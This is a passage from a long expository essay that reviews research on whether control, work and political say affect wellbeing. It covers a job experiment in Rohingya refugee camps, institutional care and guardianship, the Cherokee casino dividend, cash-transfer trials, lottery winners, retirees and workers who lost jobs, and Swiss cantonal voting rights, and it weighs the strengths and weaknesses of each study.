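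Hussam and colleagues recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45 from 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned whole blocks to one of three groups. In 83 blocks, participants got a part-time job for eight weeks. About three days a week, they walked round their block four times and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. They earned an average of 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. In 33 blocks, participants got the same 450 taka just for answering a five-minute weekly survey. In the other 33 blocks, they got 50 taka for the survey.

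Like Langer and Rodin, the researchers assigned groups of neighbours together, but they had dozens of blocks in each condition, so the peculiarities of any one block have little effect on the results. The table shows the effects of the job and the cash, each compared with the group that got only 50 taka. Except for the overall index, which combines the other seven measures, the effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores differ. Positive numbers mean improvement.

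| Outcome | Job | Cash alone | Probability of so large a gap between job and cash by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall index | 0.21 | 0.06 | Below 0.001 |
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.002 |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.026 |
| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.032 |

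The job improved the overall index almost four times as much as cash did, and cash's effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Hussam and colleagues compare the fall in depression with the 0.15 reduction from a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, whose results they could not easily have faked to please the researchers.

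Life satisfaction is the exception, rising nearly as much with cash as with work. A researcher who had asked only about life satisfaction might have concluded that money was enough, but the depression scores would have led to the opposite conclusion.

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages, including zero. About 70% were willing to work unpaid (66% in the abstract). Of all the workers, 55% preferred unpaid work to being paid 200 taka for a short survey, although 200 taka was about as much as the average participant had in savings at the start. Almost everyone who wanted the extra week completed it. Some may have hoped the work would lead to a permanent job. Hussam and colleagues tested a version of that explanation by giving a random half of participants a certificate to show to future employers, which made no difference to how the workers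 felt.

Men and women may have benefited for different reasons. Men's index rose by 0.23 with the job and 0.05 with cash, while women's rose by 0.17 and 0.09. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, a summary by the organisation that did the fieldwork, reports that women gained nearly as much from cash alone. Men with jobs rated themselves as more valuable to their families, whereas men who got only cash tended to rate themselves slightly lower. Among women, cash with or without a job strengthened the belief that they should take part in household decisions, so provision may have given them a little agency. However, the analysis included only 223 women, and the job's effect on the overall index did not differ reliably between the sexes.

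The job gave people very little power to decide anything, since the researchers set the task, the days and the pay. Workers still reported a stronger sense of control over their lives, so people can feel more in control without controlling much more. Mill would have put little value on such a feeling. Lack of work had harmed the refugees, and an undemanding job relieved some of that harm while leaving them as powerless as before. Someone could easily have blamed the harm on their lack of agency.

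Hussam and colleagues narrowed down the source of the benefit but could not identify it. Workers felt worse the longer it had been since they last worked, which suggests that doing the work mattered more than having a job. Giving some of them a calendar of their working days in advance made no measurable difference. People who had spent more of their day idle before the experiment did not gain more from the job. The strongest clue was that workers felt more valuable to their families, but the researchers did not vary that feeling separately.

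They also checked for harm six weeks after the work and payments stopped, and found none. Former workers still reported better wellbeing, less stress and a greater sense of control than people who had received only the small fee. This is more encouraging than the decline Schulz and Hanusa found. The refugees knew from the beginning that the job would last eight weeks, which may have made its end easier. But six weeks is short, and Schulz and Hanusa first followed up after two years.

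Most of the refugees could not cover their basic needs, and many sold part of their rations to buy salt and vegetables. The weekly 450 taka probably at least doubled what they could consume, yet it did little to reduce their depression. Work might matter even more to people who have no material worries, or it might matter less because they also have hobbies, travel and good schools to fill their time. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other places and jobs. They studied a part-time clerical job with a fairly kind employer, in a population with very little else to do.

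### Control that someone else can take back

In all of these experiments, whoever granted the control could withdraw it. The nursing home's administrator could have cancelled the choices she offered, the students eventually stopped visiting, and the monkeys' levers worked only because the researchers had connected them. Pettit would say all the participants remained dominated. The experiments compare a provider who lets people decide small things with one who doesn't, so they are relevant to Tocqueville's worry about everyday subjection, but they did not change anyone's power over the provider.

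Testing the effects of a political say would be much harder. A researcher can give a plant to one resident and not to her neighbour, but can't do the same with self-government, because a group's rules apply to all its members. Each community would therefore count as a single case, and comparing only two would have the same problem as comparing the two floors. The experiment would need dozens of communities, some of them willing to go without political power, and a provider willing to provide for them all equally well.

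It would also need to run for a very long time. Mill thought the damage from a good despot could take two generations to appear. The longest follow-up here lasted three and a half years and involved people near the end of their lives. Care homes, psychiatric institutions and guardianship orders have taken control away from far more people for much longer, but nobody assigned those people at random.

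## Institutional care and legal guardianship of adults

### One place, one authority, one schedule

The sociologist Erving Goffman spent a year observing a large mental hospital in Washington and wrote *Asylums* (1961), the best-known account of what institutions do to the people in them. He defined a *total institution* as a place where many people in a similar situation live and work together, cut off from the wider society for a long time, under formal administration. Most adults sleep, work and relax in different places, with different companions and under different authorities, but inmates of a total institution do all three in one place, under one authority and on one schedule. Goffman's examples included prisons, mental hospitals, army camps and monasteries.

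Goffman described how institutional life wears down a resident's sense of self, beginning with the loss of roles. A woman who enters a hospital for years stops being an employee, a neighbour and, for most purposes, a mother, because she is separated from the outside world day and night. She may never make up the time she would have spent on education, courtship or raising children. On admission, staff take her life history, photograph and weigh her, and she loses many of the possessions she used to show others who she was.

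Staff can use what a resident does in one part of her life against her in another. A man living at home who sulks at breakfast won't hear about it from his employer, but on a ward a nurse writes it down and a doctor raises it as a symptom. If he protests, that goes into his notes too. Goffman called this *looping*. Staff also give small privileges in return for obedience. Some residents withdraw or resist, while others build a fairly contented life out of whatever the institution offers, which Goffman called *colonisation*. The textbook chapter *Total institutions* says he considered the damage so severe that a former inmate may be incapable of normal life outside.

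Goffman had no comparison group and measured nothing, so his book is more useful for suggesting how harm might happen than for showing how much occurs. Monks, one of his own examples, also live by one schedule under one authority and give up most of their former roles, but they chose to do so and can usually leave. If monks fare better than mental patients, the routine alone can't be the cause of the patients' harm. The difference might be due to consent, respect, or the fact that monks were not ill when they arrived.

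### Three mental hospitals

The psychiatrist John Wing and the sociologist George Brown tried to measure the harm. In *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia* (1970), they compared long-stay patients with schizophrenia in three English mental hospitals in 1960 and followed them until 1968. They rated how impoverished each patient's social surroundings were and, separately, the patient's "clinical poverty", meaning flat emotions, little speech and social withdrawal. As they expected, the two were strongly correlated in 1960.

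That association could run in either direction. A bare ward may make people withdraw, but staff may also put withdrawn patients on the barest wards, or give up talking to people who never answer. The follow-up was a better test because conditions improved in all three hospitals, so patients should have become less withdrawn if bare surroundings were the cause. *Institutionalism and schizophrenia 30 years on* (Curson, Pantelis and colleagues, 1992) reports that the evidence for cause and effect was weak and applied to only some of the patients. Much of the withdrawal visitors saw on the wards was probably part of the illness.

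The improvement that did occur is weak evidence about the effect of control, because Wing and Brown found that it was most closely associated with a fall in the time patients spent doing nothing. A hospital can fill the day with workshops and outings without letting patients decide anything. Similarly, researchers in the Rohingya camps relieved depression with a job whose terms the researchers set.

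In *The nature of institutionalism in mental hospitals*, Wing also found that the longer patients had been in hospital, the less they wanted to leave, regardless of their age and clinical condition. He treats this gradual acceptance of hospital life as central to institutionalism. It may be an example of the sour grapes that Elster described, but it could also be a selection effect. Patients who badly wanted to leave may have pressed for discharge and got it, so those still there after twenty years would be the ones who had minded least from the start. Comparing long-stay patients with recent arrivals can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly, ideally including after they had lived somewhere else.

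### Leaving Pennhurst

Researchers studied residents of Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania state institution for people with intellectual disabilities. In 1977 a federal judge, Raymond Broderick, ruled that Pennhurst could not provide adequate care and that its residents should receive services in the community. It had 1,154 residents when he issued his order in March 1978. On average they were 39 years old and had lived there for 24 years. Most had severe or profound disabilities, and about half could speak very little or not at all. Most of those who left moved into ordinary houses with two housemates, where staff were present whenever the residents were home.

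Conroy and Bradley (1985) followed Pennhurst's residents for the US government in *The Pennhurst Longitudinal Study*. Their main measure was a 128-point scale of everyday skills and independence, such as dressing and eating, which they filled in by interviewing staff. They matched each of 191 people who had moved with someone still at Pennhurst who was of the same sex, close in age, and had similar starting scores for skills and problem behaviour.

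| | Movers | Matched stayers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday skills, 1978 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| Everyday skills, 1983 | 66.3 | 55.7 |
| Problem behaviour, 1978 (higher is better) | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Problem behaviour, 1983 (higher is better) | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| Hours of training and therapy at home per month, 1983 | 104.5 | 156.0 |
| Hours at a day programme per month, 1983 | 120.7 | 33.1 |

Conroy and Bradley say that the movers gained ten times as much as the stayers. This ratio makes the benefit sound larger than it was, because the stayers gained almost nothing and even a small change in their gain would greatly alter the ratio. The movers gained 10.8 points more than the stayers. The published test statistic implies a standard deviation between people of about 26 points, so the benefit was about 0.4 standard deviations. That is still a substantial change for people who had spent most of their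 lives in an institution, and it is evidence against the idea that long confinement leaves people unable to live outside.

Selection probably doesn't explain the gain. Conroy and Bradley tracked 92 people through five assessments. At Pennhurst their average score barely changed, from 51.4 in 1978 to 51.6 in 1980. After they left, it rose to 59.9 in 1982 and 65.2 in 1983, then stopped rising. If the movers had been faster learners, their scores should have risen before the move too. A more serious worry is that different staff answered the questions before and after the move, and people who had just set up a new home may have been inclined to see progress. Part of the gain may also reflect new opportunities, since residents can't make breakfast if they aren't allowed in the kitchen.

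The cause of the gain is much harder to identify. The movers got more control, but they also got smaller homes, more privacy, different staff and food, and a place to go every weekday. They spent nearly four times as many hours in day programmes as the stayers did. Conroy and Bradley also compared the community homes and found that people did better in those that resembled ordinary life, and slightly better in smaller ones. But after adjusting for residents' abilities, they found hints that people in more regimented homes progressed more. They called this result tentative, and they distrusted many of their scales for rating homes. Still, if control had been the main cause of the gain, one would expect people in less regimented homes to progress more.

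Pennhurst also did not provide well for its residents. Evidence at the trial indicated that the average resident had lost skills while living there. Conditions improved afterwards, and by the early 1980s residents as a whole were gaining about a point over five years. Better provision may have stopped the decline without producing nearly as much progress as people made after leaving.

### What the residents wanted

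The researchers also interviewed 56 residents who could speak, and used check questions to discard inconsistent answers. In 1980, while still at Pennhurst, 39% consistently said they wanted to stay and 23% consistently said they wanted to live elsewhere. The rest contradicted themselves or didn't answer. Of the 30 who had moved by 1984, 12 had consistently said they were happy at Pennhurst, and 22 consistently said they were happy in their new homes.

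Some of that increase could have come from the method. Everyone gave more consistent answers the second time, so more people could count as consistently happy even if nobody's feelings had changed. But the 26 who stayed also became more consistent without reporting more happiness, which makes this explanation less likely. Conroy and Bradley suspected that the residents had rarely been asked what they thought about anything important, and that the first interview had set them thinking.

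The interviews don't fit the sour-grapes explanation well. If residents had talked themselves out of wanting to leave, their contentment should have weakened as leaving became a real prospect. Those who stayed saw more than half of the institution's residents leave and were as satisfied as before. One man, Steve, said he had been very happy at Pennhurst and was even happier in his group home. He may have had nothing to compare Pennhurst with. Someone in that position never formed a wish for a different life, so he had none to give up, and his satisfaction is little evidence of whether he would prefer one.

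Steve praised the staff's kindness and the bell they had put in his bedroom so he could call for help at night. Another man, Bruce, liked earning money, seeing his sister and having weekends to himself. Of the things the two men valued, only Bruce's free weekends clearly involved personal control.

### Larger reviews and smaller effects

Later studies mostly agree that people do better after leaving institutions, but they disagree about how much. *Effect of deinstitutionalisation on quality of life for adults with intellectual disabilities* (McCarron, Lombard-Vance and colleagues, 2019) pooled five studies with 246 participants and found that quality of life rose by about two standard deviations within a year of the move. Effects of that size are rare in social research, and the job in the Rohingya camps reduced depression by only 0.24 standard deviations. One reason for the large effect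 is that many of the questionnaires measure things like access to the community and chances to make choices, which institutions restrict by design, so the move itself raises the score. The review found no significant improvement in two small studies of people with mild or moderate disabilities.

An Australian study in their review comes closer to separating the effect of moving somewhere better from the effect of moving to an ordinary home. When one institution closed, 30 residents moved to houses scattered through the suburbs, and 30 similar residents moved to "cluster centres", groups of houses for 20 to 25 people with an administrative centre. After two years, quality of life in the cluster centres had risen by 103.5 points on the study's scale, and people in the scattered houses scored 39.2 points higher than those in the centres. If both groups started level, the gain in the centres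 was nearly three-quarters as large as the gain in the scattered houses. Another 19 people in the review moved only to refurbished units in a different institution, and their quality of life also improved. People seem to get much of the benefit of leaving a bad institution even when they move to a better one.

Findings also depend on who answers the researchers' questions. *A Systematic Review of Outcomes for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Rubenstein, Glasby and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 British studies of people who had left long-stay hospitals. Four studies that relied heavily on answers from staff or relatives found that quality of life had risen, while three in which researchers took more care to ask the people themselves found no change. Most former patients preferred their new lives, but a minority were less happy, and some would rather have been back in hospital. Gains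 often levelled off after the first few years. In one study, 20 men had better material conditions after six years but still lived institutional lives, and the quality of their support depended on who managed the home.

American results vary as well. *Longitudinal changes in adaptive behaviors of movers and stayers* (2005) compared 150 people who moved with 150 matched people who did not. The movers became more independent and better at household tasks, while the stayers lost social and cognitive skills. But *Longitudinal study on the adaptive and challenging behaviors of deinstitutionalized adults* (2002) found that in Minnesota, people who moved into one type of licensed community facility lost everyday skills, while those supported through a more flexible funding programme stayed about the same. The evidence on psychiatric patients has similar weaknesses. *Mental health supported accommodation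 services*, a systematic review, found 28 usable studies of people resettled from mental hospitals, only one of which was a randomised trial.

The most direct attempt to isolate the effect of control is a Spanish study. *Empowering lives* (Navas, Arias and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 people who left institutions with 72 who stayed. Before the moves and nine months after, staff rated each person's quality of life and their opportunities to choose in 26 areas, from meals to who worked in the home. Navas and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate the direct benefit of moving from the benefits that came through increased choice and participation. They concluded that moving alone was not responsible for the improvement, and that people benefited when they had constant support to make decisions.

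This is among the best evidence for the psychological claim in institutional care, but it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The same staff rated both choice and quality of life, so an enthusiastic carer would have rated both higher. The quality-of-life scale follows a standard scheme in which self-determination is one of eight components, so more choice raises the score almost by definition. The people who moved had wanted to leave, so it is hard to say how someone content to let others decide would fare.

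### What a guardianship order takes away

Moving into an institution changes almost everything about a person's life at once. *Guardianship*, a legal order that gives one person the power to decide for another adult, could in principle change only who decides. The adult may keep the same bedroom, meals and carers.

In the United States, a relative or a public agency usually asks a court for a guardianship order. The judge considers medical or other expert evidence about whether the adult can make decisions. If the judge finds that she can't, the court appoints a guardian, often a parent. A limited order covers only some matters, such as money or medical treatment. Under a full order, the guardian may decide where she lives, what treatment she gets and how she spends her money, and in some states she also loses the right to vote or to marry without permission. The guardian reports to the court,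 usually once a year. To get her rights back, she generally has to persuade a judge that she no longer needs a guardian, which is difficult because she may not be free to hire a lawyer.

The main source of American data is National Core Indicators, which surveys people who use state disability services. In its surveys, people without guardians are more likely to have a paid job, to live independently, to have friends other than staff and relatives, and to go on dates. They also have more say over where they live and how they spend the day. Campaigners often cite these gaps as evidence that guardianship harms people.

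The gaps could be large even if guardianship had no effect. Suppose that 30% of people with mild disabilities and 5% of people with severe disabilities have jobs, whether or not they have guardians. Suppose also that courts mostly appoint guardians for severely disabled people, who make up 70% of those with guardians and 20% of those without. Then 25% of the people without guardians would have jobs, compared with 12.5% of those with them. An observer might credit the doubled employment rate to legal freedom, but the difference would come entirely from whom the courts had placed under guardianship.

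Researchers can remove some of this selection effect by comparing people with similar diagnoses and abilities. They can't easily adjust for things that surveys miss, such as an anxious parent who would have discouraged a job with or without a court order. Better evidence would come from a state that changed its law and ended many guardianships at once, or from courts that randomly assigned similar cases to strict or lenient judges. Without such evidence, the surveys show that people under guardianship live more restricted lives, but not how much of the restriction the order causes. A causal effect is most plausible for the gap in choice, because the order is meant to take choices away.

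### Deciding with help

*Supported decision-making* is the main alternative to guardianship. The adult chooses people she trusts and signs an agreement that sets out what they will help with. If she needs an operation, her brother might go with her to the appointment, explain the risks in simpler words and help her tell the surgeon what she wants. The decision is legally hers, even if he thinks it is a mistake.

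This approach has strong support in international law. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Governments must give them access to the support they need to use that capacity, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this as requiring governments to replace guardianship altogether. Several governments disagree and keep guardianship as a last resort. The committee's position resembles Kant's because it rests on equal rights, so it would hold even if guardians usually made good decisions.

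There is little evidence on how people fare under these agreements. A two-year pilot in Massachusetts that began in 2014 had nine participants, and an earlier trial in South Australia had about two dozen. Neither assigned people at random, and both relied on volunteers, most of whom had someone they could trust. Trials this small can show that an arrangement is workable, but they can't establish that it is safe, because even if none of nine people came to harm, the true risk of harm could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

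Defenders of guardianship care most about safety. An old man with dementia may send his savings to a stranger who phones every day. A supporter can warn him, but a guardian can block the payment. A woman with the delusion that her insulin is poison may die if her supporters respect her wishes, and a man who hoards rubbish and stops eating may refuse all help. Some people can't express any view about complicated matters. Supporters who interpret the gestures of someone who has never spoken are making many of her decisions themselves, and a court at least requires a guardian to account for those decisions. These people may have to lose legal control to stay alive, and a guardian may preserve the money and health they need for any control they have left.

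But guardians can steal or neglect, and the person under their power may be unable to dismiss them and have to depend on a court noticing. Loving relatives can also be wrong about what is good for someone. Before the moves from Pennhurst, Conroy and Bradley found that 83% of families were satisfied with the institution and 72% were unlikely to agree to their relative leaving. Many believed that their relatives couldn't learn anything more. After the moves, the families' views of community homes changed dramatically. If relatives had been able to veto the moves, many residents would probably have missed a change that left them more capable and, among those who could be interviewed, happier.

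More of the Pennhurst residents interviewed had wanted to stay than to leave, but a judge ordered that the institution be replaced by community care. Most of the people he was deciding for had not asked him to, yet his decision proved right on most of the measures that Conroy and Bradley used. The case therefore doesn't vindicate the residents' own judgement either.

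## Income without work: dividends, lottery wins, retirement and job loss

Most people in institutions or under guardianship have neither a job nor control over their lives, so the lack of either could cause their troubles. Other people live on money they did not earn, or have stopped working, but still run their own lives and have the same vote as their neighbours. If unearned income or idleness is harmful by itself, it should harm these people too.

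### The Cherokee casino dividend

In 1993 researchers began the Great Smoky Mountains Study, which followed 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13 in western North Carolina. About a quarter were American Indian, and the rest were mostly white. In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino on its reservation and began sharing part of the profits equally among its members, whether or not they worked. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) puts the average payment at about $6,000 a year per adult. For many households, that came to between a quarter and a third of their income. Families outside the tribe received no payments, so they served as a comparison group.

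Costello, Compton and colleagues (2003), in *Relationships between poverty and psychopathology*, compared the children's psychiatric symptoms in the four years before the casino opened and the four years after. The payments moved 14% of the families out of poverty. Before the casino, children in these families averaged 4.28 symptoms, compared with 2.75 for children who had never been poor. Afterwards they had no more symptoms than the never-poor children, while children who stayed poor still had many. Only defiant and antisocial behaviour improved, and anxiety and depression did not change.

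All adult members got the same payment, so whether a family left poverty also depended on its other income. The parents who escaped poverty may have already been finding better jobs. Akee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing children of different ages. The youngest had lived with the extra income for six years of childhood and the oldest for only two. The researchers used the differences between non-Indian children of the same ages to estimate what would have changed without the payments. Four more years of payments to one parent raised a child's chance of finishing high school by age 19 by about 15 percentage points. The standard error was about 7 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 points.

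Almost all the gains in schooling went to children from families that had been poor. In the version published in 2010, Akee and colleagues estimate that an extra $4,000 a year gave children in the poorest households one more year of education by age 21. The extra money also cut the chance of committing a minor crime at ages 16 and 17 by 22%. The earlier version reports no effect on arrests between 18 and 21, perhaps because parents had less influence by then.

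The benefits seem to have lasted into adulthood, though their cause is less certain. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, interviewed the participants again at ages 25 and 30. After adjusting for childhood circumstances, they found that the American Indian participants had about a third as many anxiety symptoms as the others and half as many depression symptoms. These differences are large, and they are in symptoms that the payments had not affected in childhood. Copeland and colleagues suggest that the benefit shows up in whatever problems matter most at each age.

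But the tribe also spent half the casino's proceeds on the community, and everyone who got the cash was American Indian, so another difference between the two populations may explain part of the gap. Copeland and colleagues reply that people did better the longer their families had received payments. But their main test counts the non-Indian participants as having zero years of payments, so it partly repeats the comparison between the two populations.

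There is little sign that the money made people passive. Akee and colleagues found that neither mothers nor fathers left the labour force, and parents supervised their children more closely. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) found that the money had no effect on whether parents voted but made children from the poorer families more likely to vote as adults. Someone who shares Mill's fear that comfortable subjects lose interest in public affairs might have expected voting to fall.

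But the Cherokee's own elected government owned and ran the casino, and it decided how to split the profits between cash and community projects. Members who disliked the split could vote for leaders who would change it. The dividend is therefore good evidence that unearned income is compatible with doing well when the recipients have a say over it. No comparison group received the same cheques from a company or a federal agency on its own terms, so we can't tell how these families would have fared under that arrangement. The dividend is also better evidence about escaping poverty than about abundance, since $6,000 a year left many families poor.

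### A thousand dollars a month

A randomised trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch gave larger payments to adults in Texas and Illinois. In the trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *Does Income Affect Health?*).

Recipients' stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell considerably in the first year. These effects had faded by the second and third years, according to OpenResearch's own report, quoted in Futurism. Miller and colleagues also found that recipients used hospitals more and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. But their self-rated physical health did not improve, Karoub reports in *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs* (2024). Among the narrower gains, recipients were 20% less likely to say that drinking interfered with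 their responsibilities, according to Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* (2024).

OpenResearch says the benefits faded because cash can't cure chronic illness or supply missing childcare and affordable housing. People may also have got used to the money, or begun to worry about losing it. The Cherokee payments had no planned end, so families could treat them as permanent, and most of the measured benefits went to children, whom the trial's health results don't cover. Both sets of findings can therefore be right. Neither suggests that unearned money is bad for people, but the trial suggests that a researcher who stops after a year may greatly overestimate how much good it does.

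### Lottery winners and retirees

The cash trial's participants could not afford to give up work for good. The September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues is the broadest survey of the evidence on people who can afford to, or who have no choice. They compared unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. They searched academic databases, looked for gaps, and searched again, giving priority to meta-analyses, studies that follow the same people for years, and natural experiments. They used their own judgement rather than a fixed protocol to choose and interpret the studies, so another team might have chosen different ones.

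Chan and colleagues conclude that three factors explain why some people thrive without work and others don't. The first is agency and choice, meaning whether people chose to stop working and whether they keep some power afterwards. The second is whether they have other sources of what work provides besides pay. The third is the social setting, including norms about who ought to work and the strength of the safety net. Chan and colleagues also conclude that a universal basic income would fall well short of securing wellbeing, although their review excluded trials of basic income.

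Lottery winners are the closest example of people who gain abundance by luck. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues cite, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. Instead of quitting, many used the money to work more flexibly, taking a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cutting their hours. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones.

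A Swede in her thirties could not live on $400,000 for the rest of her life, so her decision to keep her job is weak evidence of what she would do in a world of plenty. The American figures are better evidence, because winners who kept working had received an average of $5.2 million, which is enough to stop. But if 85% to 89% of that sample kept working, those who quit must have won roughly $18 million to $23 million on average. So the share who want to work may shrink as winnings grow. Winners may also like work partly because they have gained control over it, since they no longer need the job and can leave at any time. None of these figures show whether the winners who quit were less happy than those who stayed.

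Retirees are the best evidence of how people fare when they stop working, because there are millions of them. In large surveys, more than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In a study that tracked people through retirement, wellbeing stayed much the same for about 70%, fell and then recovered for a quarter, and improved for 5%. On average, retirement slightly weakens people's sense of purpose, but it often strengthens that sense in people who leave gruelling jobs with little autonomy.

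Idleness seems to cause harm that contented retirees might not notice. Researchers who compared countries with different pension rules found that early retirement causes a significant drop in cognitive ability, and later studies in Britain and the United States found similar effects. These retirees had kept their votes and gained free time, so a loss of agency is an unlikely cause. Volunteering may protect against some of the decline. Studies have found benefits from as little as an hour a week, though many of them compare volunteers with non-volunteers, and healthy people are probably more likely to volunteer.

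### What people lose with a job

Losing a job is far more dangerous than retiring. Chan and colleagues cite a Danish study of factory closures, in which workers' mortality was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs than it would otherwise have been. If two in 1,000 workers would normally die in a year, that means between three and four deaths. Twenty years later, their mortality was still 11% higher. Deaths from suicide, traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness all rose. The closures were a natural experiment, so earlier illness can't easily explain these increases.

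These workers lived in a democracy with a generous welfare state. They kept their political say and control over most of their private lives, but many still suffered serious harm.

One explanation is Jahoda's theory that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose the benefits of work other than pay. She called pay the *manifest* benefit of a job, and the five others, such as status and a structured day, its *latent* benefits, because people get them without seeking them. A factory worker goes in for the wages, but the shift also gets him out of bed, puts him among colleagues and gives him an answer when someone asks what he does. If Jahoda was right, a provider who replaced only the wages would leave most of the harm in place.

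The psychologist David Fryer disagreed, arguing that poverty causes most of the harm of unemployment because people with no money can't plan their future or act on their plans. On his account, unemployment reduces agency, but a provider could restore much of it with a reliable income. An Australian study of unemployed people found some support for both theories. Financial strain was the best predictor of poor wellbeing. Lack of status, structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but lack of social contact and activity did not. However, the researchers questioned people only once, and depressed people may take a bleaker view of both their finances and their standing. The Rohingya experiment, in which a job relieved depression much more than the same money alone did, is stronger evidence for Jahoda, at least among people with almost nothing else to do.

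### Retiring from unemployment

Many unemployed people eventually reach pension age, when society stops expecting them to work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used this change to study which part of unemployment lowers wellbeing. They compared people who retired from a job with people who retired after long-term unemployment, using a German survey of the same people, repeated every year from 1984 to 2009.

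| | Retired from a job | Retired from long-term unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 2,115 | 696 |
| Life satisfaction before retiring (0–10) | 7.17 | 6.12 |
| Life satisfaction after retiring (0–10) | 7.16 | 6.47 |
| Change in household income, adjusted for household size | −3.3% | +6.2% |

People who retired from unemployment had no job before or after, so retirement gave them no new routine, colleagues or activity, and only slightly more money. Yet their life satisfaction rose by about a third of a point. They were still less satisfied than other retirees, but a similar gap had existed when both groups were working. Men who retired from unemployment gained 0.41 points more than comparable men who retired from a job, while the difference for women was smaller and less consistent.

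Hetschko and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in social category. A jobless man of 59 is failing to do what people expect of someone his age, but at 62 he is an ordinary pensioner, even if he lives in exactly the same way. Status is the only one of Jahoda's five benefits that retirement plausibly restores. Chan and colleagues report other findings that are consistent with this explanation. Unemployment hurts people less when their partner or many people in their region are also out of work. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age.

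Choice can't account for much of the German result. Anyone on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, and Hetschko and colleagues suspect that such rules covered most of the people they studied. But retirement may have increased personal control in other ways. A pension is more secure than unemployment benefit, and pensioners no longer have to show an official that they are looking for work. People who had been job hunting did gain more than those who had not, though the estimate is imprecise. The researchers also left out retirees who hoped to work again, the people most likely to have resented retiring.

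In the paper, Hetschko and colleagues hold the failure to meet the norm "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. In their VoxEU summary, they describe the loss of identity as the major part of the long-term psychological harm. This more careful claim fits the evidence better. Life satisfaction is also the measure most likely to reflect a change in norms. The factory closures also raised deaths, and nobody has shown that relabelling unemployed people as retired would prevent those.

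### How much depends on choice

Chan and colleagues put agency and choice first among their lessons. Their main evidence is that the 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced to retire have worse physical and mental health than those who retired by choice.

The effect of being forced to retire is hard to isolate because illness is one of the most common reasons for it. A builder whose back gives out at 58 loses his job and his health together, and he would probably be in pain and low spirits even if he had chosen when to retire. Others are laid off or have to leave to nurse a relative, and either could make them miserable by itself. Chan and colleagues point out that the gap remains after adjusting for health, income and life events. The adjustment helps, but a survey question about health captures only part of how ill someone is. Depressed people may also be more inclined to remember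 their retirement as forced. A better test would compare equally healthy people before and after a law that makes everyone stop working at a certain age.

The German pensioners are also a problem for the conclusion. Many of them had no choice about retiring, yet on average they became more satisfied. Perhaps people care less about who makes a decision than about whether it gives them the life they want. Chan and colleagues' evidence on mothers fits that reading. Mothers at home who wished they had a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who worked because they needed the money and would rather have been at home. That study measured whether women had the life they wanted, which a woman can have without having chosen it. A provider who guessed people's wishes accurately might do nearly as well by this standard as one who asked.

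Choosing when to stop work is also only a small part of personal control, and is separate from having a political say. Apart from the Gulf citizens, the people in the review generally had as much political say as their working neighbours, so comparing the two groups can't show the effect of losing it. At most, the evidence supports the psychological claim for one kind of personal control.

Chan and colleagues rely on the Gulf states and on spouses who live on a partner's income as evidence about the longer-term loss of power. Women with their own earnings are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45% and men's by 21%, largely because many of the women gave up years of earnings to raise children. This bears on the durability claim because a wife may live well on her husband's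 salary for thirty years and learn how little of it she controls only when the marriage ends. Even so, she can usually ask a court to make him share his savings or pay maintenance, an option the subjects of Pettit's potentate lack.

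## Political say and life satisfaction across regions and countries

Lottery winners, pensioners and laid-off factory workers all kept their votes, so studying them can't show how much a vote matters to life satisfaction. For that, researchers usually compare places whose residents have differing political say. Some of the most careful comparisons come from Switzerland, where 26 cantons share a national government but give their citizens different powers over the law.

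### Voting on laws in Swiss cantons

Swiss citizens can overrule their cantonal parliaments by popular vote. With enough signatures, they can force a vote on changing the canton's laws or constitution (an initiative) or on blocking a new law or a large spending plan (a referendum). In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) scored each canton from 1 to 6 on how easily citizens can force these votes, based on factors such as how many signatures are required and how long citizens have to collect them. Geneva scored lowest, at 1.75, and Basel-Land highest, at 5.69.

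They then used a 1992 survey in which more than 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. After adjusting for age, sex, education, income, employment and type of community, they found that each extra point on the index went with a 2.8 percentage point rise in the share of people who were "completely satisfied". Between Geneva and Basel-Land, the cantons with the widest gap in political rights, that comes to about 11 points, roughly half the 21-point drop that went with unemployment. Political rights also affected everyone in a canton, while few people were unemployed.

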